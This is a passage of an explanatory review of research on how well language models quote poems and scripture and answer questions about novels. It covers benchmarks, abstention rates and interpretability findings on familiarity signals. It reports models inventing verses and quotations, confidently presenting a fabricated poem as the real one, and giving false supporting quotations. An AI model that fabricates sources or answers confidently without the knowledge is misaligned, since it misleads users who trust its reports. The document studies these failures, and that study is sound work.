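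The errors also differed between the two tasks. When models failed to identify a book, they named another popular book in 61% of cases and abstained in 39%. One common mistake was to name J.K. Rowling correctly but choose the wrong *Harry Potter* novel. When they failed to supply a missing name, they gave a wrong character name in 93% of cases and abstained in 0.1%. Some of these names came from the same book, and others matched the language of the passage, such as a Spanish name in a Spanish text. The two prompts differed, so these rates don't cleanly measure willingness to guess. Still, the wrong names are what one would expect from a model that has stored a book's setting but not its details.

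### Completing a line of verse

Quotation is a stricter test than question answering because a correct summary of a line doesn't count. *GhazalBench* (Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) tests quotation with the ghazals of Hafez and Saadi, two classical Persian poets whom Iranians often quote in conversation. A ghazal is a short poem made up of couplets that share a meter and a rhyme, and each couplet has two parts, called verses. When quoting a couplet, one person may recite the first verse and expect another to supply the second. The benchmark reproduces this exchange with 438 couplets by Hafez and 498 by Saadi.

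In the completion task, a model receives the poet's name and the first verse and has to write the second. In the recognition task, it chooses the second verse from three options. One wrong option comes from the same poem, and the other comes from a different poem by the same poet, in the same meter and with a similar meaning. Random guessing would score 33%.

After standardizing the spelling, Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh score a completion as successful if it is an exact or partial match for the printed verse. An exact match can differ by at most one character, or by two or three for longer verses. A partial match can have a character edit distance of up to 20% of the verse's length. The second verses average about 31 characters, and at that length a partial match can have up to six characters wrong, which is enough for a whole wrong word.

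For comparison, the researchers gave the models lines from Shakespeare's sonnets and had them write the next line. All seven models date from 2025, and none could search the web. The researchers ran the Saadi test on only three of them because of the cost.

| Model | Hafez completed | Hafez recognized | Saadi completed | Saadi recognized | Shakespeare completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 44.5% | 92.9% | 2.6% | 85.5% | 92.6% |
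| DeepSeek R1 | 9.6% | 58.9% | 0.4% | 61.2% | 91.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7.1% | 50.9% | 0.4% | 56.0% | 80.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.6% | 66.0% | – | – | 96.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.7% | 46.3% | – | – | 19.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.2% | 51.6% | – | – | 6.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.2% | 49.1% | – | – | 0.6% |

GPT-5.2 could complete almost none of Saadi's couplets, yet it recognized the right verse 85.5% of the time. Some of that accuracy must come from memory, but a model could also beat chance by noticing which option fits the first verse in theme or style. The models seem to have used such clues, because when they were wrong they tended to choose the option from the same poem. On Hafez, GPT-5.2's recognition rose to 100% when the prompt included a prose explanation of the couplet. That score is poor evidence of memory, because the explanation states the verse's meaning and the model only has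 to match it.

Language can't easily explain the difference between the two poets, since both wrote in Persian and in the same form. Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh suggest, but cannot check, that Hafez's poems appeared more often in the models' training data. More frequent exposure is also a likely reason for the high scores on Shakespeare, but English and Persian verse differ in too many other ways for the comparison to confirm this.

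Extra hints did not always help. GPT-5.2 completed 51.6% of the Hafez couplets when it also had the prose explanation, but its score fell back to 44.5% when the explanation was paraphrased. The benefit seems to have come from words the explanation shared with the verse rather than from its meaning. Giving GPT-5.2 two important words from the missing verse lowered its score to 33.8%, and giving it every word in scrambled order lowered it to 23.1%. With Saadi, the same scrambled words raised its score from 2.6% to 15.9%. Perhaps the first verse is enough for a model to recall a well-stored couplet, and extra material interferes, whereas a model that has not stored the couplet benefits from having the words. This is only a guess, because the prompts also differed in other ways.

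Training a model as an assistant may also weaken recitation, consistent with what Ma and colleagues found for *Alice*. The base version of Gemma 2 9B completed 20.6% of the Shakespeare lines, compared with 4.6% for its chat version. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were 8.3% and 2.0%. Different prompts could account for part of the gap, since the base models received only Shakespeare's name and a line to continue, while the chat models received instructions.

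The completion task gave models no obvious way to abstain. The prompt told them to return a genuine verse in a fixed format, without inventing anything or adding an explanation. Under these conditions, models made more errors per question on the less familiar poet. GPT-5.2 failed on 97.4% of Saadi's couplets and 55.5% of Hafez's. The central claim predicts more errors on a partly stored text than on a nearly unknown one, which is the reverse of this result, but the claim concerns models that are free to decline.

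### What a failed quotation looks like

Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh sorted the failed completions into four kinds. A model may invent a plausible verse, paraphrase the correct verse in prose, give only part of it, or supply a real verse from another poem. Their appendix gives examples of each kind but no counts.

In one example, DeepSeek R1 quoted a verse from the wrong poem. It needed the verse that describes someone as a servant of Farrokh, "like Hafez", but gave a line from a different Hafez ghazal, about being free of everything that takes on the color of attachment. A reader who checked only whether Hafez wrote the line would find that he did and might accept the quotation.

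Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced a prose paraphrase of Hafez's verse. The correct verse calls on the listener to remember the lovers who drink wine, while Claude's version asks the listener to spare a thought for lovers who have been left with nothing. The general request is the same, but the wine and Hafez's wording are missing. The prompt included a prose explanation of the couplet, so Claude may have reworked that explanation rather than a memory of the poem.

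In another example, the missing verse describes the dawn breeze ruffling the tresses of a hyacinth. R1 was given two words from the verse and began correctly with the hyacinth's tresses, but then described them clustering on the branch of a rose. The appendix lists this answer as incomplete, but it is also a faulty reconstruction within a single line, because R1 invented an ending in much the same style.

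Earlier chatbots made larger inventions. In *The Chatbot and the Canon*, D'Souza and Mimno (2023) tried to retrieve 240 English-language poems by 60 poets from ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They counted a poem as retrieved if the edit distance between the output and the poem was no more than 30% of the poem's length, a loose standard that allows for differences between editions. ChatGPT retrieved 72 poems when given the poet's name and the first line, but only 26 when given the first line alone. Whether a poet appeared in the 1983 edition of the *Norton Anthology of Poetry* predicted retrieval better than the poet's century, race or gender, or the length of the poet's Wikipedia page.

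Whether a model reproduces a text it has stored can depend on the prompt. Given only "I, too, sing America", the first line of a poem by Langston Hughes, Google's PaLM continued with amber waves of grain and purple mountains, images familiar from the song "America the Beautiful". When asked for the poem by Hughes, it produced the actual text, so it had stored the poem all along. A line given alone can be an invitation to write something new, so the first response was not really a misquotation, but it would have misled a user who took it for Hughes's poem.

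In February 2023, D'Souza and Mimno asked ChatGPT to recite a poem by Eve Ewing about sharpening an oyster knife. It invented a poem that repeated the phrase "I mean" and somewhat resembled Ewing's style. When they questioned the text, ChatGPT apologized and invented a completely different poem, which it confidently presented as the correct version. By July, it instead replied that there was no known poem with that title, added that the poem might be too recent or little known, and recommended Ewing's published collections. This reply was much safer for the user, although the poem does exist. ChatGPT had become much more likely to abstain over those five months, but its memory of the poem may not have changed.

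A model may have stored a text even when it declines to recite it. One day in July, ChatGPT refused to provide Sylvia Plath's "Daddy" because of copyright, then recited it later that day. It retrieved some poems every time, some about half the time and some rarely.

### The right words with the wrong reference

Quoting scripture usually means giving a reference as well as the words, and a model can get either one wrong. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of annotated answers to Arabic questions, includes a question about which surah (chapter) of the Qur'an contains two places for prostration. The model correctly named the surah, al-Hajj, and gave verse 18 for one of the places. Its only error was giving verse 29 for the other, which is in verse 77.

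An answer can also credit a quotation to the wrong speaker. Ziani (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations and Recovering Verified Answers in Arabic Islamic Question Answering*, describes an answer that quotes a prayer from Qur'an 7:89 and credits it to the prophet Hud, although the verse is part of the account of the prophet Shu'ayb. A version of Gemma 4 that Ziani had trained to detect such errors accepted the answer, probably because the prayer would suit either story. In another case, the detector correctly rejected an answer that named Anas ibn Malik as the last of Muhammad's companions to die. But when it then had to choose the true answer from six options, it chose Anas ibn Malik, so a model can evidently recognize a wrong answer without knowing the right one.

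In *Visual Sanad*, Abtahi, Shahid and Maksud (2026) measured how often models accept a wrong reference for a quotation. They paired each of 100 Qur'an verses in English with its true reference and three false ones. They turned the pairs into images, some plain and some with decoration or a heading such as "Verified Citation Record", and asked models whether the quotation and reference matched. GPT-5.5 accepted none of the 1,800 images with false references, and GPT-4o accepted about 15%. Seven of the eight models with downloadable weights accepted more than 80%.

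GPT-4o's errors look like those of a model that has partly stored the Qur'an's numbering. It accepted 2.8% of false references to a distant verse in the same surah, but 17.7% of those to a nearby verse and 24.2% of those to a verse elsewhere that shared some of the same words. It seems to have stored roughly where a verse belongs, but not always its exact number. Most of the downloadable models approved true and false references at almost the same rate, which suggests that they had stored little relevant information and approved whatever reference they were given.

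These models rarely abstained, even when they lacked the knowledge to answer. The instructions allowed them to abstain when they could not determine the answer, but no model did so on more than 0.62% of the images. MiniCPM-V 4.5 never abstained, and it gave wrong answers marked as high confidence on 74.5% of all the images. It had almost no usable knowledge, yet it made far more confident errors than GPT-4o, which had a good deal. This counts against the assumption that a model will decline to answer when it does not know a text. However, it does not test how models handle an unseen book, because they recognize the Qur'an as a famous work even if they cannot place its verses.

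Multiple-choice results show a similar range of ability. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models in Arabic on tasks such as finding the surah a verse comes from or choosing the text for a given verse number. The wrong options included similar verses and verses two places away. Some verse numbers did not exist, and the correct answer was then that there is no such verse. Scores on the Qur'an questions ranged from 32.4%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, to 99.3%. The best models have clearly solved this kind of recognition, but the GhazalBench results are a reason not to assume they can quote equally well.

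Good evidence about unaided quotation of scripture is scarcer. Best of AI's *Can LLMs Accurately Recall the Bible* (2024) summarizes tests by Ben Kaiser, in which large models such as GPT-4o and Llama 405B recalled verses and chapters accurately. Medium-sized models tended to preserve the sense of a verse, and small ones often mixed translations or made up text. In Israel365 News' *YouVersion CEO* (2026), Bobby Gruenewald, who runs the Bible app YouVersion, claims that the best models misquote the Bible at least 15% of the time and that some models do so as much as 60% of the time. The article mentions both altered punctuation and invented verses, which are not equally serious errors. One cannot compare these percentages with Kaiser's results without knowing which verses, translations and models they are based on.

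Quotations inside longer writing are harder to score. In *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?*, Mushtaq, Naeem and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 50 essays on Islamic topics, which another model graded with access to the Qur'an and web search. GPT-4o averaged 3.38 out of 5 for citations, including its use of sources, and 4.43 for keeping to its theme. The citation grade can't be converted into a misquotation rate, but it suggests that the essays' sourcing was weaker than their organization.

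### Invented misquotations and copied ones

Some misquotations are much older than language models. Many people remember Hamlet saying "Alas, poor Yorick! I knew him well", but Shakespeare wrote "I knew him, Horatio". A model that gives the popular version is most likely copying it from its training data rather than inventing it, and may have stored the correct line as well.

Benchmarks rarely make this distinction. GhazalBench compares each answer with one printed edition, so it counts an established reading from another edition as a failure if the wording differs by more than the permitted amount. Verses that mix Bible translations are even harder to classify, because the model may have copied each phrase exactly from a real translation but combined them into a verse that appears in none.

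Searching the web for the exact wrong wording does not always show whether a model copied an error or made it up. The verse number 29 in the prostration example could have come from a single mistaken website or from the model itself, and search engines do not cover everything in a training set.

Asking the model again can be more informative. ChatGPT's two versions of Ewing's poem had almost nothing in common, so it is very unlikely that either was a widespread misquotation. Asking again would reveal little about the errors in GhazalBench, because Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh had the models generate answers greedily, which usually gives the same result every time. A single answer can hide how uncertain the model was. In the *Gatsby* passage, a slight misquotation was barely more probable than Fitzgerald's own words.

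## How accurate are models on famous books, with and without the text?

Readers are more likely to ask a model what happens in a book than to ask it to continue a passage. Several benchmarks use questions about whole novels, mainly to measure how well models read long texts. Most include a closed-book run, in which the model is given only the title and the question. These runs are useful evidence of what models remember, although they rarely record when a model declined to answer.

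### Answering with only the title

*NovelQA* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,305 questions about 89 English novels. The question writers, mostly literature students, chose novels they had already read. Some questions are about central events, but others are about details few readers could recall, such as how many times Kitty kisses Walter in *The Painted Veil*. The researchers also designed some of the question templates after looking for weaknesses in GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, so a typical reader's questions would probably have been easier.

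A version of GPT-4 from January 2024 got 60.94% of the questions right closed-book when it could choose from four options, but only 34.30% when it had to write a short answer. Guessing accounts for much of this gap. Suppose a model knows the answers that it can write unaided, a share *f* of the total, and picks an option at random for the rest. Its multiple-choice score would then be

*f* + (1 − *f*)/4.

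For GPT-4, this is 34.3% + 16.4% = 50.7%. The table gives the same estimate for the other models.

| Model | Closed-book, written answer | Closed-book, four options | Four options, estimate from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.30% | 60.94% | 50.7% |
| Claude 2.1 | 22.36% | 51.77% | 41.8% |
| InternLM2 20B | 15.51% | 33.05% | 36.6% |
| InternLM2 7B | 14.12% | 33.58% | 35.6% |

GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 beat the estimate by about ten points. They may have recognized some answers they could not produce, as the models tested on WikiProfile did, or ruled out options that did not fit the novel. GPT-4 also wrote the wrong options, which the researchers then checked, and this could have raised or lowered its score. The two InternLM2 models did slightly worse than the estimate, so their higher multiple-choice scores need not reflect any extra knowledge.

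GPT-4 failed on 65.7% of the questions that called for written answers, which are closer to what a reader gets from a chatbot. Most of these failures were probably wrong answers rather than refusals to answer, because the prompt told the model to try its best and gave it no way to decline. It is unknown how many errors GPT-4 would have made if it had been free to decline.

Wang and colleagues suggest that models miss minor details because films, reviews and fan works leave them out when condensing a novel's story, so these details appear less often in training data than the main plot does. The researchers use this to explain errors that models made when given the text, but it seems to apply even better to closed-book answers, which have no source other than training data.

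Multiple-choice scores can also make a model look as if it remembers a book when it is only choosing the most likely option. *DetectiveQA* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) has 1,200 four-option questions about classic detective novels in English and Chinese. Given only the title and author, GPT-4 answered 43.16% correctly, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. But Qwen 2.5 7B scored 40.58% and GLM-4 9B scored 40.33%, though models that small should have stored much less about the plots.

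One sample question shows how this could happen. It asks why Miss Sainsbury Seale, a character in an Agatha Christie novel, has disappeared. The options are that she left voluntarily, met an untimely end, eloped or lost her memory. A model that doesn't know the novel could still guess that someone who vanishes in a detective story is dead.

Claude 3 Opus was an exception, scoring only 23.43% with the title and author, compared with 81.95% with the text. Xu and colleagues also had GPT-4 check how many of the detective's reasoning steps appeared in each response. Claude had the highest title-only score of any model on this measure, at 16.22%, compared with 10.99% for GPT-4. It would probably not have come first if it knew nothing about these novels. Perhaps Claude often discussed the case but declined to pick an option, which would count as a wrong answer. The published scores do not separate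 abstentions from errors, so this is a guess.

Pham, Chang and Iyyer (2025) report the lowest closed-book scores in *CLIPPER*. They used language models to write pairs of claims about books from Project Gutenberg, one true and one subtly false. A model gets credit only if it judges both claims correctly, so random guessing would succeed on 25% of pairs. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 32.8% and 51.4% when given the book. With only the title and author, all three scored 0.0%. Pham and colleagues conclude that any memorization of the books did not affect the models' performance on the task.

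But a score of zero doesn't show that a model lacks knowledge, because random guessing would almost certainly score higher. The test set contains about 500 pairs, and the probability that a random guesser would fail on every one is 0.75⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁶², so the models must have been responding systematically. A model that calls every claim false, perhaps because it has no text to check the claim against, gets half of the individual claims right and every pair wrong. A model that always abstains would also score zero.

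A second control supports this explanation. When the researchers also removed the title and author, two of the three models did better with less information, scoring 20.2% and 21.7%. The zeros probably reflect how the models reacted to the prompt and are weak evidence that the books were unknown.

### Removing the questions that models remember

A benchmark meant to test reading has to exclude questions that models can answer from memory. Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this for 103 English and Chinese novels in *SagaScale*. They had the model DeepSeek-R1 write questions from each novel's page on Wikipedia or the Chinese encyclopedia Baidu Baike, together with related passages from the book. They then had GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer every question closed-book, and deleted any question that at least one of them got right.

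The process began with 11,584 questions and ended with 1,124. The closed-book filter removed more than half of the original questions because at least one of the four models could answer them from memory. Other filters removed questions that were factually wrong or that few people would ask. The closed-book result is a generous measure, since only one of the four models had to succeed, and the questions came from encyclopedia summaries, which cover the parts of a plot that a model is most likely to have stored. Even so, it suggests that by 2025 the leading models together remembered a good deal about these novels.

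The researchers then gave the remaining questions to a larger group of models, again closed-book. Scores ranged from 3.8% for GPT-4.1 mini to 11.7% for OpenAI's o1. These figures don't measure accuracy on ordinary questions, because the filter had selected questions that leading models got wrong.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the four models used in the filter, so it had already failed every question that remained. When given those questions again with the same prompt, it got 10.4% right, or about 117. Some of these may be grading errors or lucky guesses. Others may be facts that the model recalls only on some attempts, like the poems that ChatGPT recited only part of the time. A single wrong answer is therefore poor evidence that a model has not stored a fact.

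Failing a closed-book or extraction test does not prove that a book was absent from a model's training data. In *One Thousand and One Pairs*, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) warn that what the model stored may still help once it receives the text, so they used mostly recent books for their benchmark, NoCha. Readers wrote 1,001 pairs of true and false claims about 67 books, 63 of them published in 2023 or 2024.

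A filter can also fail to detect that a model remembers a book because the question is faulty. One sample question in *SagaScale*, about how Toad escapes after confessing to an engine driver, is labeled *Oliver Twist*, but Toad is a character in *The Wind in the Willows*. The error may be only in the figure, but if the models also received the wrong title, they could have failed the question despite knowing *The Wind in the Willows* well. When the researchers checked 100 of their final questions by hand, 95 were fully correct.

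Invented texts avoid the problem of prior exposure. *RECON* (Arya, 2026) used 24 computer-generated case files about crimes, medical incidents and financial fraud. Models could still guess some of the answers, so Arya gave all 1,604 questions to GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash without the files, and removed the 190 that at least two of the three models answered correctly.

This test came close to measuring how often models attempt an answer about unseen texts, which the central claim depends on. The models got specific questions about texts they had never seen, with instructions to abstain if they could not determine the answer with confidence. But the filter checked only whether answers were correct, so it counted abstentions and wrong answers together, and the published result does not give the number of each.

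None of the closed-book tests in this section so far reports errors and abstentions separately. Two of the benchmarks do for models that have some or all of the text. Arya lists accuracy and abstention in separate columns, and Du and colleagues report errors per answer for questions that models answered from retrieved passages.

### Does supplying the text remove the errors?

Supplying the text usually helps, but the benefit varies greatly with the model and the questions.

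| Study and format | Model | Title only | Text supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, written answers | GPT-4 | 34.30% | 46.88% |
| Wang and colleagues, written answers | Claude 2.1 | 22.36% | 46.04% |
| Xu and colleagues, four options | GPT-4 | 43.16% | 73.99% |
| Xu and colleagues, four options | Llama 3.1 8B | 39.42% | 28.17% |
| Du and colleagues, written answers | GPT-4.1 | 4.4% | 72.1% |
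| Du and colleagues, written answers | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.4% | 79.6% |

The large gains for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro come partly from the filter, which removed questions that could be answered without the text. They still show that a model can answer most questions about a novel's plot once it has the novel, even when it couldn't answer them from memory. Gemini got about one in five wrong, and flawed questions could explain some of those errors.

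Truncation is a simpler explanation than poor reading for GPT-4's small improvement in *NovelQA*. GPT-4 could take in at most 128,000 tokens, while the novels average more than 200,000. The researchers cut off the end of any book that was too long, so GPT-4 had to answer some questions about passages it had not received. Its written answers were right 53.64% of the time when the relevant passage was in the first 100,000 tokens, but only 32.01% of the time when it came later. The lower score is close to GPT-4's closed-book score of 34.30%, as would be expected if it often relied on memory for the later parts, although the two scores cover different sets of questions.

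Truncation might also explain one of GPT-4's mistakes. When asked who Percy Grimm is, it replied that he does not appear in William Faulkner's *Light in August*. Grimm kills one of the main characters, but he enters the story only near the end. Someone who uploads a long book may not realize that the model received only part of it.

Other mistakes occurred even when the model was given the text. In the first sentence of *Mansfield Park*, Miss Maria Ward marries Sir Thomas Bertram and becomes Lady Bertram. GPT-4 described Miss Ward and Lady Bertram as sisters, although they are the same person. Lady Bertram does have two sisters, so it is unclear whether the model misread the sentence or relied on a vague memory of the novel.

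Llama 3.1 8B did worse with the text than without it. Xu and colleagues found that the model almost never picked up clues from texts longer than 100,000 tokens. Its score with only the title probably came from choosing plausible options, and adding a long text it could not use seems to have disrupted even that. A model may therefore be unable to answer questions about a text that fits within its stated input limit.

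NoCha provides the clearest evidence about misreading, since the models had probably never seen most of the books. GPT-4o had the best score, judging both claims correctly in 55.8% of pairs. It judged 76.7% of individual claims correctly, while human readers were right on about 97% of a sample of them, so the stricter scoring by pairs accounts for much of the gap between 55.8% and 97%. Newer models have scored higher. According to Pham and colleagues, OpenAI's o1-preview led the benchmark with 67.4% by early 2025.

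Models can also give false explanations for correct verdicts. Karpinska and colleagues checked the explanations for claims that models had judged correctly, using books the researchers had read. They found mistakes in 16.9% of Claude 3 Opus's explanations, 21.7% of GPT-4o's and 45% of GPT-4 Turbo's. In one case, GPT-4o correctly rejected a claim about Laura McHugh's novel *Safe and Sound*, but supported its verdict with a quotation in which a man seizes the narrator by the neck. Neither the sentence nor the event is in the book. A model can therefore invent quotations even when it has the full text and no memory of the book that could interfere.

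Models can be more accurate when given less text. NoCha tested claims about single stories from collections, giving models either the whole collection or just the relevant story. With the whole collection, Claude 3 Opus's accuracy was as much as 44.5 points lower, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo also did noticeably worse. The two Gemini models were much less affected. For a question about one chapter, pasting in that chapter may be safer than uploading the entire book.

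A 2026 comparison had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 summarize 25 classics both from the full text and from memory. A judge assessed how complete the summaries were, not how accurate. The full-text summaries usually won, but the ones from memory won in some configurations for *Hamlet*, *Ulysses* and several other works. A summary with an invented episode could look more complete than one with a gap, so these results don't show which method produces fewer errors.

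### When the text and the memory disagree

A correct answer about an unaltered classic does not show whether the model read it in the prompt or remembered it. Changing the text can separate the two. Suppose someone gives a model a copy of *Pride and Prejudice* in which Mr. Darcy's estate is called Hartwell instead of Pemberley, then asks where Darcy lives. "Hartwell" would mean that the model used the supplied text, while "Pemberley" would mean that it relied on memory and contradicted that text.

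To test whether a model is reading a novel or recalling it, a benchmark has to change the fact that the question asks about. Changing the characters' names doesn't make a famous book unfamiliar. ∞Bench, a benchmark of long texts, replaces important names in novels to prevent models from relying on memory. When Karpinska and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from these altered novels, it recognized the originals and identified which names had changed. It could still recall the rest of the plot, so it could answer many questions without reading closely.

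A model that recognizes a book may still answer correctly about an altered copy. GPT-4 Turbo detected the changes, which suggests that it could also have reported the new names if asked about the supplied text. Errors are probably more likely when a change is small and nothing prompts the model to check for it. Such changes occur in real books, because editions, translations and adaptations differ. A reader who asks about an abridged edition might get a detail from the full novel, which would be wrong for the supplied text even though the model recalled the original accurately.

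### Looking it up

A model can also answer from relevant passages instead of a whole book. In retrieval-augmented generation, software finds excerpts that match the question and adds them to the prompt. This costs less than supplying the full text, but the answer depends on whether the search finds the right passage.

Karpinska and colleagues gave GPT-4o excerpts found by keyword matching. With five excerpts, it judged 28.2% of pairs correctly, barely above chance. With 50, which made up about 17% of a book on average, it reached 49.7%. That was higher than any other model's score with the full text, but below GPT-4o's own full-text score of 55.8%.

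When given 50 excerpts, GPT-4o scored 73.3% on pairs that one or two sentences could settle, but only 41.4% on pairs that required understanding the whole book. Search is therefore well suited to finding a name or an isolated event, but less helpful for questions about how a character changes, because the relevant evidence is spread across many scenes and the excerpts may arrive out of order.

Failed searches also made GPT-4o more likely to call true claims false. With only five excerpts, it correctly identified 90.0% of false claims but just 33.7% of true ones, apparently because it took an event's absence from the excerpts as evidence that the event had not happened. With 50 excerpts, it correctly identified 65.7% of true claims. When the search has missed a scene, a reader could easily mistake "that does not happen in the book" for the result of a thorough check.

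Such errors become less common if the model can say that the excerpts do not contain the answer. In the simplest retrieval test by Du and colleagues, the model received three excerpts and could reply that the question was unanswerable. In a second version, it could make up to eight searches of its own, but the prompt did not offer it a way to abstain at the end. Du and colleagues report that Qwen3-235B, without thinking, was 44.8% accurate in the first test and 50.4% accurate in the second. Of its answers, 16.3% were wrong in the first test and 49.3% in the second.

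The other quantities follow from these figures. The attempt rate is accuracy divided by the share of attempted answers that were right, so in the first test it was

44.8% ÷ (1 − 0.163) = 53.5%.

In the first test, errors occurred on about 8.7% of questions (53.5% × 0.163). The same calculation for the second test gives an attempt rate of about 99% and errors on about 49% of questions.

| Qwen3-235B | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
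|---|---|---|---|
| Three excerpts, abstention offered | 44.8% | about 9% | about 46% |
| Up to eight searches, abstention not offered | 50.4% | about 49% | under 1% |

Repeated searching raised accuracy by less than six points, but the number of errors rose more than fivefold. Someone looking only at accuracy would choose repeated searching. The errors probably increased mainly because the model now answered almost every question, not because of the searches. The accuracy gain can be much larger for a stronger model. Claude Opus 4 with thinking, for example, went from 47.6% to 64.8%.

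Du and colleagues also explain why a tendency to guess is more harmful when a model controls its own searches. In their simplified account, at each step the model gives a right answer with probability *a*, gives a wrong one with probability *e*, or continues searching. If the steps are independent and the model can search without limit, its chance of ending with the right answer is

*a* + (1 − *a* − *e*)*a* + (1 − *a* − *e*)²*a* + … = *a*/(*a* + *e*).

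With *a* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.05, the model is eventually right 80% of the time. If *e* rises to 0.2, that falls to 50%, because the model more often stops at a wrong answer before it reaches the right passage. With a single search, its accuracy would be 20% in both cases. Real searches are not independent, but the results across models fit this account moderately well. Models with fewer errors per answer in the single-search test tended to have lower accuracy there but higher accuracy when they could search repeatedly.

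Arya's results allow a similar comparison for texts that no model had seen. The questions are deliberately difficult, and some require tracing which conclusions still hold after a piece of evidence turns out to be invalid. The prompt explicitly allowed the models to abstain, and they lost points for wrong answers on most multiple-choice questions. The third column of figures below includes partly correct answers, because this benchmark counts only fully correct answers towards accuracy.

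| What the model received | Fully correct | Abstained | Answered, not fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file, GPT-4.1 mini | 10.7% | 3.8% | 85.5% |
| Whole file, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4% | 37.6% | 40.0% |
| Whole file, average of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8% | 12.7% | 69.5% |
| Best-performing excerpts, average of the same two models | 14.5% | 47.7% | 37.8% |

Replacing the whole file with excerpts lowered the average accuracy of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by about three points, but it nearly halved their errors per question. Most of this improvement came from answering fewer questions. The attempt rate fell from 87.3% to 52.3%, while the share of answers that were wrong fell only from about 80% to 72%.

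Even when the search found all the relevant entries, answers across the retrieval systems were fully correct on only 20.6% of questions. When it missed any, the share fell to 1.3%. These questions are harder than most that readers ask about novels, so the error rates do not apply to ordinary use.

Web search is a different remedy because the model may find a plot summary or study guide instead of the book. The nearest evidence comes from how Du and colleagues built their benchmark. They had a version of GPT-4o with web access check each proposed answer, and kept only those it confirmed. About 5% of the final questions they sampled still had some error. Checking a proposed answer is easier than finding one, and other filters had already removed many questions, so 5% is not an error rate for web search. But the remaining errors suggest that a web search can confirm a mistake about a novel,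 especially if the sources it finds contain the mistake.

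## Why does a model answer when it recognises a work but lacks the detail?

In the search tests on novels, a model made far fewer errors when the prompt gave it a way to decline. Ordinary chatbots can say that they don't know, but they often answer anyway. One explanation is that a familiar name is enough to suppress a model's tendency to decline. If so, a model that recognizes a person or book will tend to answer even when it hasn't stored the detail it needs to answer correctly.

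The evidence comes from research on what happens inside a model. A model processes a prompt in a series of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers look for patterns in the activations that correspond to a recognizable idea. One such pattern, a familiarity signal, appears when the model recognizes a name or title, whether or not it has the requested detail. A pattern may accompany a behavior without causing it, so researchers also use steering, which means artificially strengthening or weakening the pattern to see whether the output changes.

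### How a familiar name leads to an answer

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku responds to names it knows and names it doesn't. They gave it the start of a sentence about the sport that a certain Michael Batkin plays, without the usual chat format. Haiku did not know the name, and completed the sentence with "pickleball". When they asked the same thing as a chat question, it apologized and said that it could find no definitive record of him. Their account of the difference has four steps:

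1. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features (a feature is a pattern of activations with a recognizable meaning). These push the model toward declining, whatever the question is.
2. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates other features that mark an entity or an answer as known.
3. The "known" features suppress the "can't answer" features.
4. The model answers, whether or not it has stored the requested fact.

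Some of the evidence for suppression comes from steering. When Lindsey and colleagues strengthened the "known" features in the question about Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport. When they weakened the same features in a question about Jordan, it sometimes responded with words such as "Hypothetical" instead of "Basketball". Other interventions failed. For example, activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make Haiku decline the question about Jordan. Most of the successful changes had to be very large compared with normal activity. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

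They also found a case in which the mechanism seems to misfire without steering. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, Haiku answered that it could not confidently name a paper. Several of the "known" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and none were active for Batson. Weakening these features enough made Haiku decline the Karpathy question, and activating them made it give a made-up answer about Batson.

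These interventions show that the "known" features can determine whether Haiku answers. We can reasonably infer that these features normally respond to the name rather than to the missing fact. We can also reasonably infer that Haiku chose the ImageNet paper as a plausible guess, but the researchers did not trace that choice.

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had already found similar signals in the open models Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They used questions about basketball players, cities, films and songs, so their results cover titles as well as people. In Gemma 2 2B, the signal for known entities responded to *12 Angry Men*, and the signal for unknown entities responded to the nonexistent *20 Angry Men*. Strengthening the unknown-entity signal made the chat version decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and removing it from the model's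 weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the known-entity signal reduced refusals only slightly. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

Ferrando and colleagues found these signals in the base version of Gemma, before its training as an assistant, so that training probably used an existing mechanism instead of creating a new one. Strengthening the signal for unknown entities also reduced the name's influence on later parts of the model that extract facts about the entity. An unfamiliar name may therefore make a model both less likely to answer and less able to retrieve whatever it has stored.

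Neither study measured the signal systematically for partly memorized subjects. Ferrando and colleagues counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest. Discarding these entities makes the contrast clearer, but they are probably the closest equivalent to a partly memorized book. The Karpathy example is more relevant, but it is a single case. If books work the same way, the title *The Savage Detectives* could be enough to make a model name Amadeo Salvatierra's visitors, even if it had stored nothing about the visit.

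### Familiarity without reliability

A model can recognize a name long before it can answer questions about it reliably. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four sizes of the Polish model Bielik on athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each category had 42 famous names, 42 obscure but real ones and 42 invented ones. The prompts asked for one sentence saying who or what each name was.

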